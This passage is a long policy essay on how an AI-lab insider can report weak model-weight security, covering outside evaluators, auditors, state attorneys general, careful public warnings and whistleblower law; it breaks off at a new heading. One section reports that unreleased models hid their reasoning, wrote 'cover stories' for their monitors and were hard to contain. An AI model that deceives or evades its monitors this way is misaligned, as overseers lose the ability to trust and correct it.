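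METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had a safeguard that would suit insider warnings. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could tell readers about the removals and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing parts. This lets a lab protect a technical secret without making the public version look complete. METR used its access to disagree with Anthropic on one point, concluding that the company's models might already have crossed a threshold meant as an early warning.

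In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and space in its offices. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their reasoning. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto METR's conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

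A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had answered "No" to the question in his title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* He argued that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside.

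He is right about METR's authority. A bank can't ask its regulator to leave, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave. METR is more financially independent than he suggests. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses. The social ties could even help an insider, who may be more willing to talk to somebody familiar, but they also make it easier for a rumour about the source to reach the lab.

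An evaluator can also be useful before it publishes anything. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records for cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests, and reported three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August that the search had missed some records, but only because they were gathering material for METR. The missed records contained a fourth case. A lab that has to assemble evidence for outsiders may find its own mistakes. The engineer's managers might likewise look harder at the accounts if they knew someone was about to ask for a list.

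Anyone who holds such evidence also has to protect it. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that spring and used it to run up charges on public models. In May, other attackers tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by accident. They failed, and METR believes nobody got any sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. If evaluators collected insiders' reports about weight security, they would attract much more capable thieves.

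### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have committed to hiring outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. In early December, they accepted deadlines for this and other steps (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to hire an auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance.

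The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish, so a lab could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. An engineer also can't tell from the published commitments whether employees may approach the auditor or whether the public will see the results.

Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, doubts that the field is ready for audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues that companies don't make standardised risk claims that somebody could cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor could therefore end up giving little more than an opinion.

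That objection is serious for audits of whether a model is safe, but much weaker for the engineer's problem, because computer auditors routinely check who has access to what. An auditor can ask for a list of the accounts that can copy the weights, ask why each needs that permission, and test whether the list is complete. The accord's auditors may therefore be most useful on weight security, where they can use these established methods.

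A board committee may help an engineer sooner than an auditor would. Its members could overrule managers without a new access agreement. But they are part of the company and may know only what executives choose to tell them.

### Lawyers and support groups

An employee who isn't sure whether a worry is worth reporting may want advice before choosing any of these recipients. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, Karl Koch's group, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information. The engineer could ask, without naming the lab, whether it is normal for several hundred people to be able to copy an unreleased model. The answer might strengthen the engineer's case inside the lab or reveal a good reason for the arrangement.

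Psst, an American non-profit, helps isolated insiders find others who share their concerns. Employees can leave information in an encrypted digital safe, and the group's lawyers check whether anyone else has reported something similar. Two people who independently report the same weakness are more credible than one, and the company has more trouble working out who spoke first. This works less well for a flaw that only a dozen people know about, and the first person has to wait for a second to come forward while the accounts stay open.

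The engineer's own lawyer has a professional duty to keep the engineer's secrets and, unlike the lab's legal team, has no duty to the lab. The lawyer can contact an authority without naming the engineer and can advise on which documents to leave alone. But a lawyer can't check the accounts, and a law firm's letter is unlikely to persuade anyone on technical points. A small firm's computers are also easier to break into than a lab's, which is another reason to keep the list of accounts out of the lawyer's file.

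### A recipient for the engineer

No existing body combines METR's view from inside a lab, an attorney general's power to demand answers, CERT/CC's freedom to publish, and a legal right for employees to report concerns to it.

If the lab is in California, like OpenAI and Anthropic, I think the best choice is to contact the state's attorney general through a lawyer. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that existing law protects California whistleblowers who go to the government or report within the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. If he is right, an engineer who went to METR without permission would be taking a much bigger risk than one who went to the state.

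The attorney general can also enforce SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, including by staff. If the lab has promised to restrict access, several hundred unnecessary permissions may break that promise. The attorney general can then sue for a penalty, and the lab can't end the inquiry by cancelling a contract.

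The lawyer's letter should give the date of the engineer's report, the general kind of weakness, the managers' reason for waiting, and the name of someone at the lab who has the full details. It should leave out the account names and where the lab keeps the weights. The attorney general's staff may know little about AI, but they can require the lab to say how many accounts could copy the weights on the day of the report and how many can now. They could hire an ordinary computer auditor to check the answer.

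If evaluators are already working at the lab and its rules clearly let staff talk to them, the engineer should go to them first, since they might be able to confirm the problem the same day. The engineer should get that permission in writing. An attorney general's office has no duty to answer within seven days and may still be deciding whether to open a case when the model launches.

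## What a public warning can say without helping attackers

If the attorney general's office is still considering the engineer's letter when the launch approaches, the engineer may think about going public. Thieves may read the warning too, but how much they learn depends on its wording. Security researchers already use notices without details, in which they publicly disclose that a weakness exists but omit what an attacker would need to use it.

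### Naming the product within a week

On 29 July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of public notices about newly reported flaws. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires, but no technical details.

Tim Willis, who announced the trial, explained that many fixes must pass through several companies. A chip maker may repair the software that runs its chip, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone maker builds the repair into an update and the owners install it. Willis calls the wait for the phone maker's update the "upstream patch gap". An early notice lets phone makers know that a fix is coming, so they can ask for it. Google Project Zero also wanted to track how long fixes take to reach users, which is proving difficult. By 3 November 2026, it had closed 57 reports on its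 list for the year, and for 46 of them it did not know when the first user's device was protected.

An AI lab repairing its own network has no phone makers to alert. Willis conceded that for vendors like this, a notice may only bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to flaws that nobody else can fix. The main reason for the trial therefore doesn't apply to the engineer's lab, which leaves the pressure on the vendor, the part Schneier liked.

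Willis also denied that the notices help attackers, calling them "an alert, not a blueprint". Any moderately complex system has flaws, so attackers learn little from hearing that somebody has found one. But the notices do show where to look. Of the 44 flaws still open on the list in early November, 25 were in Apple's "Image Codecs", the code that turns image files into pictures. Apple had already fixed another ten there, all reported since late August. Nobody could build an attack from those entries alone, but they suggest that a search of the same code would turn up more flaws. When Simecek and colleagues told cheap AI models which files to search, the models rediscovered most of a set of known flaws. The name of a component is a rougher hint of the same kind. The most skilled attackers probably knew already that image code was worth searching, so the hint is more useful to slightly less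 skilled attackers.

Schneier worried that the notices might cause panic and that Google isn't neutral. On the second point, Ian McKellar, a reader of his blog, replied that half the flaws then listed were in Google's own products. Google has continued to list its own flaws even when this is embarrassing. In November 2026, five of the six flaws past their deadline were in Google's Android and Pixel products. Google had known about the oldest two for 231 days.

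Project Zero can say so little because it has a long record of being right and because readers know the details will follow. An unknown engineer has no such record and may never be able to publish the details, so the engineer needs facts that make the warning credible without making the theft easier.

### What each extra detail gives away

The table orders five kinds of statement by how much they would usually help a thief, using the engineer's lab as the example.

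| What the insider publishes | Example | What a thief learns | What an overseer can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broken commitment | The lab is not keeping its published promises on weight security | Security may be worse than the lab claims | Compare the promise with the lab's records |
| A security level not reached | The lab is below SL3 | Roughly what resources an attack would take | Ask for an assessment against that level |
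| A class of weakness | Too many staff accounts can copy the weights | What kind of attack to try | Ask how many accounts, and why |
| A named system | The accounts are on a particular computing cluster | Where to try it | Inspect that cluster |
| A working method | Account names and the steps for copying the weights | How to do it | Confirm the weakness at once |

An overseer who can question the lab gets most of what they need from the first three rows and can ask the lab for the rest. The system's name and the working method are most valuable to someone who has to find the weakness without the lab's help, such as a thief. This fits Swire's model, in which secrecy works best when details would help attackers a lot and defenders very little.

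The order is only approximate. Reuters' sources named a system, OpenAI's main code repository, but an outsider would still have needed to get into it. In the engineer's case, even the class of weakness is dangerous to publish. Attackers often steal passwords, so "several hundred staff accounts can copy the weights" is close to a set of instructions. Someone who had found a subtle flaw in the lab's hardware could safely reveal more.

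### Peiter Zatko's complaint about Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who uses the name Mudge, became Twitter's head of security in November 2020. Four months earlier, a 17-year-old and his friends had taken over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others. They had called Twitter employees, pretended to be technical support and asked for passwords. Twitter fired Zatko in January 2022, later citing "ineffective leadership and poor performance".

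That July, Zatko's lawyers at the non-profit Whistleblower Aid (2022) sent a complaint to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They explained his decision in terms of coordinated disclosure, a practice he had helped to create. He had spent about 14 months pressing for repairs from inside the company. The lawyers acknowledged that "exposing vulnerabilities tips off bad actors", but argued that it also informs users and can push a company to improve.

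Different readers got different versions of Zatko's complaint. He sent details and documents about suspected foreign agents on Twitter's staff separately to the Justice Department's counterintelligence section and the Senate intelligence committee. Other members of Congress received a copy of the main complaint marked "Further Redacted for Congress". According to CNN's *How Twitter's security affects your security* (2022), a Democratic congressional aide then gave the complaint to CNN, which reported on it with the Washington Post in August. Tech Policy Press' *The Twitter Whistleblower Documents* lists an 84-page redacted version among the papers the two outlets published.

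Even after the redactions, the complaint contained a lot about the types of weakness in Twitter's security and how widespread they were. More than half of the company's 500,000 servers had non-compliant operating software. More than 30% of employees' computers had security updates switched off, and about half the staff had access to live systems and user data.

Zatko went further in some passages, saying that in January 2022 more than 300 of Twitter's corporate systems and at least 10,000 of its services might still have had the Log4j flaw, which criminals and governments were already exploiting elsewhere. He also warned that even a brief simultaneous outage at a few data centres might take the site offline for weeks or permanently. The public copy blacks out what appear to be the numbers of data centres, but a footnote repeats press reports of the cities where two of them stood.

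The Log4j passage was probably the most useful to attackers, because they already had working exploits for that flaw. The information was seven months old when it became public, but Zatko had said that Twitter couldn't tell whether its repairs had worked. The claim about staff access sounds more alarming but gave attackers less new information, because the FTC had complained in 2011 that too many employees had administrative control of Twitter's systems, and the teenagers had shown in 2020 how to exploit it.

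One of the most useful passages for overseers was almost useless to an attacker. Zatko said that 46% of full-time staff had privileged access to live systems in February 2021 and 51% at the end of the year. Executives had prepared a graph for the board that covered a small part of the problem and showed access falling. A regulator could ask Twitter for the full figures and find out who was right. A 2011 FTC order also required Twitter to run a proper security programme, so the regulator had a standard to judge the figures by.

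Congress acted on the redacted version and didn't need server names to do so. The House Homeland Security Committee raised the claim about staff access in a letter, and the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing at which Zatko testified.

Leaving things out did make the complaint easier to dispute. Time compared Zatko with Frances Haugen, who had released many of Facebook's internal documents a year earlier. Haugen's readers could see what Facebook's own safety teams had written, while Zatko's had to rely largely on his reputation. Twitter called his account "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies". People took Zatko seriously anyway because he was one of the most respected figures in computer security, an advantage the engineer would not have.

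Zatko's complaint reached CNN through Congress. An engineer who writes to legislators should therefore assume that a reporter will eventually read the letter, and should put anything dangerous in a separate document for an office used to keeping secrets, as Zatko did with the evidence about foreign agents.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Zatko knew Twitter from the inside, but a person can sometimes raise a serious question about weight security using only public facts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) includes protections called ASL-3, which are partly meant to prevent theft of model weights. Anthropic first applied them to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

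Oliver Habryka runs the online forum LessWrong and does not work for Anthropic. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, made the following argument:

1. Anthropic had promised to be highly protected against most attackers, including other companies' corporate espionage teams.
2. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Claude through their cloud services, so their data centres held copies of its weights.
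3. A team with the backing of a senior executive at one of those companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. Someone with that much access could probably extract the weights, since few data centres have the special protections needed to prevent it.

Habryka followed something close to coordinated disclosure. He sent roughly the same argument to an Anthropic employee one to two months before publishing it. He published it when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, which he thought made the problem worse.

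Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. The argument then turned to the meaning of "insider", as Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the standard in May 2025. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the term covered people at partner companies with authorised access to the weights. Habryka had taken it to mean only Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he and others had expected. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access, and thought it would be hard for those without it to copy the weights, but he agreed to argue for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

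Habryka's main argument gave thieves very little. The people best placed to use it were executives at three of the world's largest companies, and they already knew who could enter their own data centres. He put the chance that any of the three would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year at about 6%. I think his postscript was a mistake, though. It suggested that Microsoft's data centres were substantially less secure than the others, so that many more groups might now be able to steal the weights. This directed ordinary thieves to a named company, on evidence he said he was not confident in, and he didn't need it to make his case about the broken promise.

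The dispute gave overseers a precise question: how many people outside Anthropic can reach machines that hold its weights, and which of them does the standard cover? Clinton had a fair security reason not to answer in public, but without an answer, readers couldn't tell who was right. An evaluator such as METR could examine the arrangements in confidence and publish only whether Anthropic was meeting its standard.

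Warnings of this kind depend on companies making clear promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the 2026 version of the policy still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections once its models reach certain thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But it turns some of Anthropic's earlier commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, and introduces public roadmaps whose security goals Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". These changes may be more honest about what one company can achieve alone, but they leave insiders with fewer broken promises to report and make it more likely that they will have to describe the weakness itself.

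### Warnings that name no weakness

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon had not called the safety work fake.

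Coxon described no particular weakness, so thieves learned nothing from him. Yet his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. In *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), the blogger paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting one.

Paddo attributes the huge audience for Coxon's warning to the replies. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, with a similar message, had reached about 6 million. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Other staff at both companies also supported parts of the warning. The replies can't be the whole explanation, since the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story 18 minutes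 before Coxon's first post and the public was already worried about that summer's AI break-ins. But they made the warning more credible without adding technical detail. Confirmation from a few colleagues could do the same for the engineer's warning.

Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do. That is a little unfair, because one of Coxon's posts suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. A legislature can debate that ban, but a regulator who read the posts would not have known which records to ask for.

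*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report, gave regulators slightly more information. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them.

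A thief could conclude that the unreleased models were worth stealing, but the companies had already made this obvious by publishing mathematical proofs that such models had helped to find. The claim about cover stories is more useful to overseers because it concerns test results that a regulator could demand. But the article doesn't specify which company's models did this, so each company can leave the other to answer. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. The sources could probably have named the company and the kind of test without helping a thief, though this might have made them easier to identify.

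### When is publicity worth the risk?

A toy model helps to show how cautious a warning has to be. Suppose thieves have a chance *a* of stealing the weights in each month that the weakness is secret, and that the lab would take *T* months to fix it. Publicity adds *u* to the monthly chance but cuts the repair time to *t* months. As long as the risks are small, the total chance of a theft is about *aT* if the insider stays silent and (*a* + *u*)*t* if the insider publishes. Publishing therefore lowers the total risk when

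*u* < *a*(*T* − *t*)/*t*.

If *a* = 0.5%, *T* = 24 and *t* = 9, all invented figures, the limit is 0.5% × 15/9, or about 0.83% a month. At that limit, publicity would raise the monthly risk from 0.5% to about 1.33%, and the total risk would be about 12% with or without publicity. The next table uses the same figures, with invented values of *u* for different warnings. It gives the exact chance of a theft, which is slightly lower than the approximation.

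| What the insider publishes | Added monthly risk *u* | Time to repair | Chance of theft before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 24 months | 11% |
| A broken commitment | 0.1% | 9 months | 5% |
| A class of weakness | 0.5% | 9 months | 9% |
| A named system | 2% | 9 months | 20% |
| A broken commitment, and the lab ignores the publicity | 0.1% | 24 months | 13% |

In the last row, publicity doesn't speed up the repair, so *t* equals *T* and the limit is zero. Even a very careful warning then makes a theft more likely. Shortening the repair from 24 months to 20 raises the limit to only 0.1% a month.

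An insider can't know beforehand whether the lab will respond. Suppose publicity has a 50% chance of cutting the repair time to 9 months and otherwise changes nothing. The average repair then takes 16.5 months, and the limit drops from 0.83% to about 0.23%. By the table's figures, the insider could still report a broken commitment but not a class of weakness.

If a confidential report might work, publicity should be compared with that report rather than with silence. If a letter to an attorney general would get the weakness fixed in 12 months without alerting thieves, publicity would save only three months, and the limit would be 0.5% × 3/9, or about 0.17%. This is a strong reason to try the confidential route first and to publish only when it seems to have stalled.

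Nobody knows the values of *a* or *u*, and a real *u* would change over time, probably jumping at first and then fading as thieves tried and failed. The model also leaves out reasons to publish that are unrelated to theft, such as the public's interest in knowing whether a lab keeps its promises. It is still useful because the insider has to consider whether a warning will get the weakness fixed sooner. Reaching more than 100 million people, as Coxon did, doesn't mean it will. A much smaller audience might be enough if it included someone who could demand the lab's records.

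The numbers are more favourable to the engineer because the accounts can be closed quickly. If the launch is two months away and publicity would get the accounts closed in a week (a quarter of a month), the limit is seven times *a*, or 3.5% a month. A general warning would probably stay below that limit, but a warning that almost any employee's password is worth stealing might exceed it, especially if the managers kept the accounts open until the launch anyway.

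### A sentence the engineer could publish

Suppose the attorney general's office has had the engineer's letter for some weeks and has not contacted the lab. If the lab has made public commitments on weight security and the exposed accounts breach them, the engineer could publish this:

> "In March I reported that [the lab] was not meeting its published commitments on protecting model weights. The problem remains, and I have told the attorney general's office who at the lab has the details."

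The date makes it harder for the lab to claim later that it first heard of the problem from someone else, a claim Microsoft's president made about the AD FS flaw. Reporters and investors can look up the published commitments that the warning mentions. The attorney general's office, and anyone who might press it to act, can learn from the last part that the details are available without further investigation.

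The sentence doesn't mention that the weakness involves accounts, or how many. It also omits the managers' plan to wait for the launch, which would tell thieves how long they have. "The problem remains" does tell a thief that the lab has an unfixed weakness. I think that is acceptable, because the Financial Times has already reported that OpenAI and Anthropic may fall short of SL3. Without that phrase, the lab could reply that it fixed the problem long ago.

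If the lab has promised nothing specific, the engineer could write that the lab's protection of model weights is below SL3. A thief would then have a better idea of the resources needed to steal them, but not of the method.

The lab may deny either version. The engineer can prepare by publishing a cryptographic hash of the original report alongside the sentence. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and anyone who later receives the file can check that it produces the same code. The engineer could then prove that the report existed on that date and had not changed since, without making its contents public. The file should include random text so that nobody can work out its contents by guessing. A hash doesn't show that the report is true, so the engineer would still need a colleague, an evaluator or the attorney general's office to confirm it.

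Once the lab has closed the accounts and checked for other copies of the weights, the engineer can safely publish that several hundred accounts could be used to copy an unreleased model's weights and that managers knew this for ten weeks. Outsiders could then judge how serious the problem was and whether the managers had a good reason to wait.

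## Legal protection for the person who warns

If the engineer published that sentence while the accounts were still open, the lab could probably legally fire them for it. American whistleblower laws mostly protect employees who warn their managers or a public authority, and rarely cover a warning to the public. Security researchers who published flaws once had hardly any legal protection either. They have since gained some, mostly through promises from companies and prosecutors, but those promises don't help an employee much.

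### Two lawsuits over conference talks

In July 2005, Michael Lynn was due to show the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas how an attacker could take control of Cisco routers, which carried much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already fixed the flaw he used. But Cisco and Lynn's employer, the security firm Internet Security Systems (ISS), decided that he shouldn't give the talk, and workers tore his slides out of the printed conference book. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway. Cisco and ISS sued him the same day, and he settled the next day by accepting a permanent ban on discussing the material.

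Three years later, three MIT students planned a talk at DEF CON about flaws in the fare cards of Boston's transit system. The transit authority sued them two days before the talk, and a federal judge temporarily barred them from giving it. The order did little to keep the flaws secret, because the conference had already handed out the slides and the authority had attached the students' more detailed confidential report to its public court filing. Ten days later another judge refused to extend the order. He thought the federal hacking law the authority relied on, which covered sending harmful code to a computer, probably didn't cover speaking to an audience.

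The engineer's position is closer to Lynn's than to that of the students, who owed the transit authority nothing. Lynn's employer could argue that it owned the research he had done for it and that he still had to keep it confidential after he resigned.

### Promises not to sue or prosecute

Companies that wanted to hear about flaws began to offer researchers a safe harbour. In 2018 the file-storage company Dropbox promised not to sue people who followed its disclosure policy. It also promised that if somebody else sued them, it would make it known that they had followed the policy.

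In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing for a flaw or trying to correct it, take care to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make the product or its users safer. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can withdraw it.

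Both kinds of promise deal with the accusation that a researcher broke into a computer. The engineer had permission to use the lab's network, so the lab would more likely object to what the engineer told other people. It could fire the engineer or sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement without alleging hacking.

Such agreements can continue to restrict people after they leave. In May 2024, reporters revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad promises not to disclose information or criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although he had nearly $2 million at stake (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The press coverage led OpenAI to apologise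 and promise not to enforce the terms, but Kokotajlo could not have known that it would, and few employees could afford to take the same risk.

### What California protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits what a contract can forbid. Under the text published by FindLaw, a company that trains the most advanced models may not punish a "covered employee" for certain reports, or use a contract to prevent them. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

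- The company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by not following its published safety framework.

If the lab's framework promised to restrict access to the weights, the engineer would do better to report that the lab had broken that promise. The engineer would then need only a reasonable belief, even a mistaken one, that the lab had done so, and wouldn't have to predict a disaster. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that California's older, general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53 to the government, even one who isn't "covered".

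If the framework contained no relevant promise, the engineer would have to rely on the provision for catastrophic risk. The FindLaw text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It helps the engineer that the definition covers storing a model as well as using it. But the model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

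This has odd results for stolen weights. The risk could count if a thief might use the model to make a nerve agent, but the Institute for Law & AI thinks it would not count if the thief might direct the model to attack a power grid, however large the attack, because a human would be in charge. The engineer would therefore need some idea of what the unreleased model can do, which someone who works on account permissions may not have.

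The law is also unclear about who is covered. It defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For this purpose, those incidents include theft of model weights that leads to death, injury, or property damage or loss. (The rule on reporting incidents to the state leaves out property.) A broad reading of the definition includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, while a narrow one might include only a few people on a safety team. A researcher who came across the accounts while doing other work could easily fall outside it.

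SB 53 does not protect contractors. An earlier version of the bill covered them, but the California Legislature removed that coverage. This is a serious gap, since labs often hire contractors to test their models and may learn of a weakness from them first.

### Who may hear the warning

The choice of recipient matters as much as the content of the warning. The next table compares SB 53's special protection for covered employees with a U.S. Senate bill that has not become law and with the immunity in the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which prevents a company from winning a trade-secret claim over certain confidential disclosures.

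| Recipient | SB 53 | Senate bill, if it passes | Trade-secret immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's manager | Yes | Yes | Doesn't arise |
| State attorney general | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Federal agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| The employee's own lawyer | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | No |
| Press or public | No | No | No |

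The trade-secret immunity applies only when somebody is reporting or investigating a suspected breach of law, and it doesn't stop an employer from firing the person. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) defends the immunity's limits, arguing that sharing a trade secret does harm when it reaches people who will copy the company, so an employee should be able to show it to officials but not to the public. The argument is even stronger for warnings about the security of model weights, because the wrong reader could use one to steal the whole model.

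Employees may not know that they can go to the government. In a survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee said they knew of no government channel and thought that using one would have breached their confidentiality agreement. SB 53 requires companies to inform covered employees of their rights, through a permanent notice at work or in writing every year.

### Updates for the employee, and remedies after a dismissal

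When an employee of one of the largest developers uses SB 53's anonymous internal channel, the company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. The company must also share each report and its response with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in that report.

The monthly update would help the engineer, who could use a vague answer as evidence that the managers were stalling. The quarterly update to the directors might come too late. If the launch is two months away, they could first hear of the exposed accounts after it. The company also has to report progress but doesn't have to make any, so it could send several updates on time while the accounts stayed exposed.

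An employee can use the channel in "good faith", but SB 53 forbids retaliation only if the employee had "reasonable cause" to believe what they reported, which is a stricter test. An employee who reported an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the law doesn't explicitly bar a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report. It also found no guarantee of confidentiality for reports to the attorney general.

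An employee who qualifies has a fairly strong position in court. Suppose the lab fires the engineer two weeks after the letter to the attorney general and blames poor performance. The engineer must show that the letter more likely than not contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired the engineer anyway. While the case is pending, the engineer can ask a judge for a temporary order, and the judge must consider whether the dismissal would deter other staff from speaking up. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

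The state's own penalty is small by comparison, since the labour commissioner can fine a company at most $10,000 for a violation. SB 53 counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $10,000 in under 11 minutes.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, it gives the attorney general no clear mandate to intervene unless the lab has broken the law. The attorney general may therefore not act on the engineer's report, which is another reason to identify any promise in the lab's framework that the lab has broken.

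### New laws in other states

Connecticut and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that follow California's in many respects. Connecticut's ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October, and the largest developers must have an anonymous channel by 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Connecticut's law doesn't require companies to publish a safety framework, so employees can't rely on a breach of one. The attorney general can seek only $1,000 per violation.

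Connecticut does add a duty that would help the engineer. Developers must immediately eliminate the dangers reported to them, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026). If the exposed accounts counted as a catastrophic risk, managers in Connecticut could hardly justify waiting until after the launch. But Connecticut defines catastrophic risk about as narrowly as California does, so the same argument over what a thief might do would have to be settled first.

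Illinois's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that it requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates and lets covered employees use the attorney general's workplace hotline. From 2028, the largest developers must also hire an independent auditor every year.

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but the state's general whistleblower law protects workers, including contractors, who report serious dangers to health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person and no law forbids it. A contractor who noticed poor security for model weights at a lab in New York might therefore be better protected than one in California.

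### A federal bill that would cover the engineer

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", defined as any lapse in security that could allow someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. The several hundred exposed accounts that can copy an unreleased model's weights would clearly qualify. The engineer wouldn't have to show that 50 people might die, or that the lab had broken any law.

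The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Someone who won a case could get their job back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill would also protect reports of a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used that phrase for decades and that courts haven't taken it to mean a catastrophe.

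A claim could still take a long time. Employees would first complain to the Department of Labor under procedures borrowed from aviation law. The department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by Boeing employee John Barnett, according to Wilson and colleagues. The AI bill would let an employee move the case to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days, but the launch that worried the engineer would probably be over by then.

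The bill has stalled. Senators referred it to a committee on the day they introduced it, and Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action up to June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. A wider draft law, the Great American AI Act, also contains protections for whistleblowers. None of these had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. If the original bill hasn't passed when the new Congress takes over in January 2027, it will lapse and a senator will have to reintroduce it.

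Even if it passes, the bill won't protect the engineer's published sentence. The only outsiders it lists are regulators, law enforcement and Congress.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

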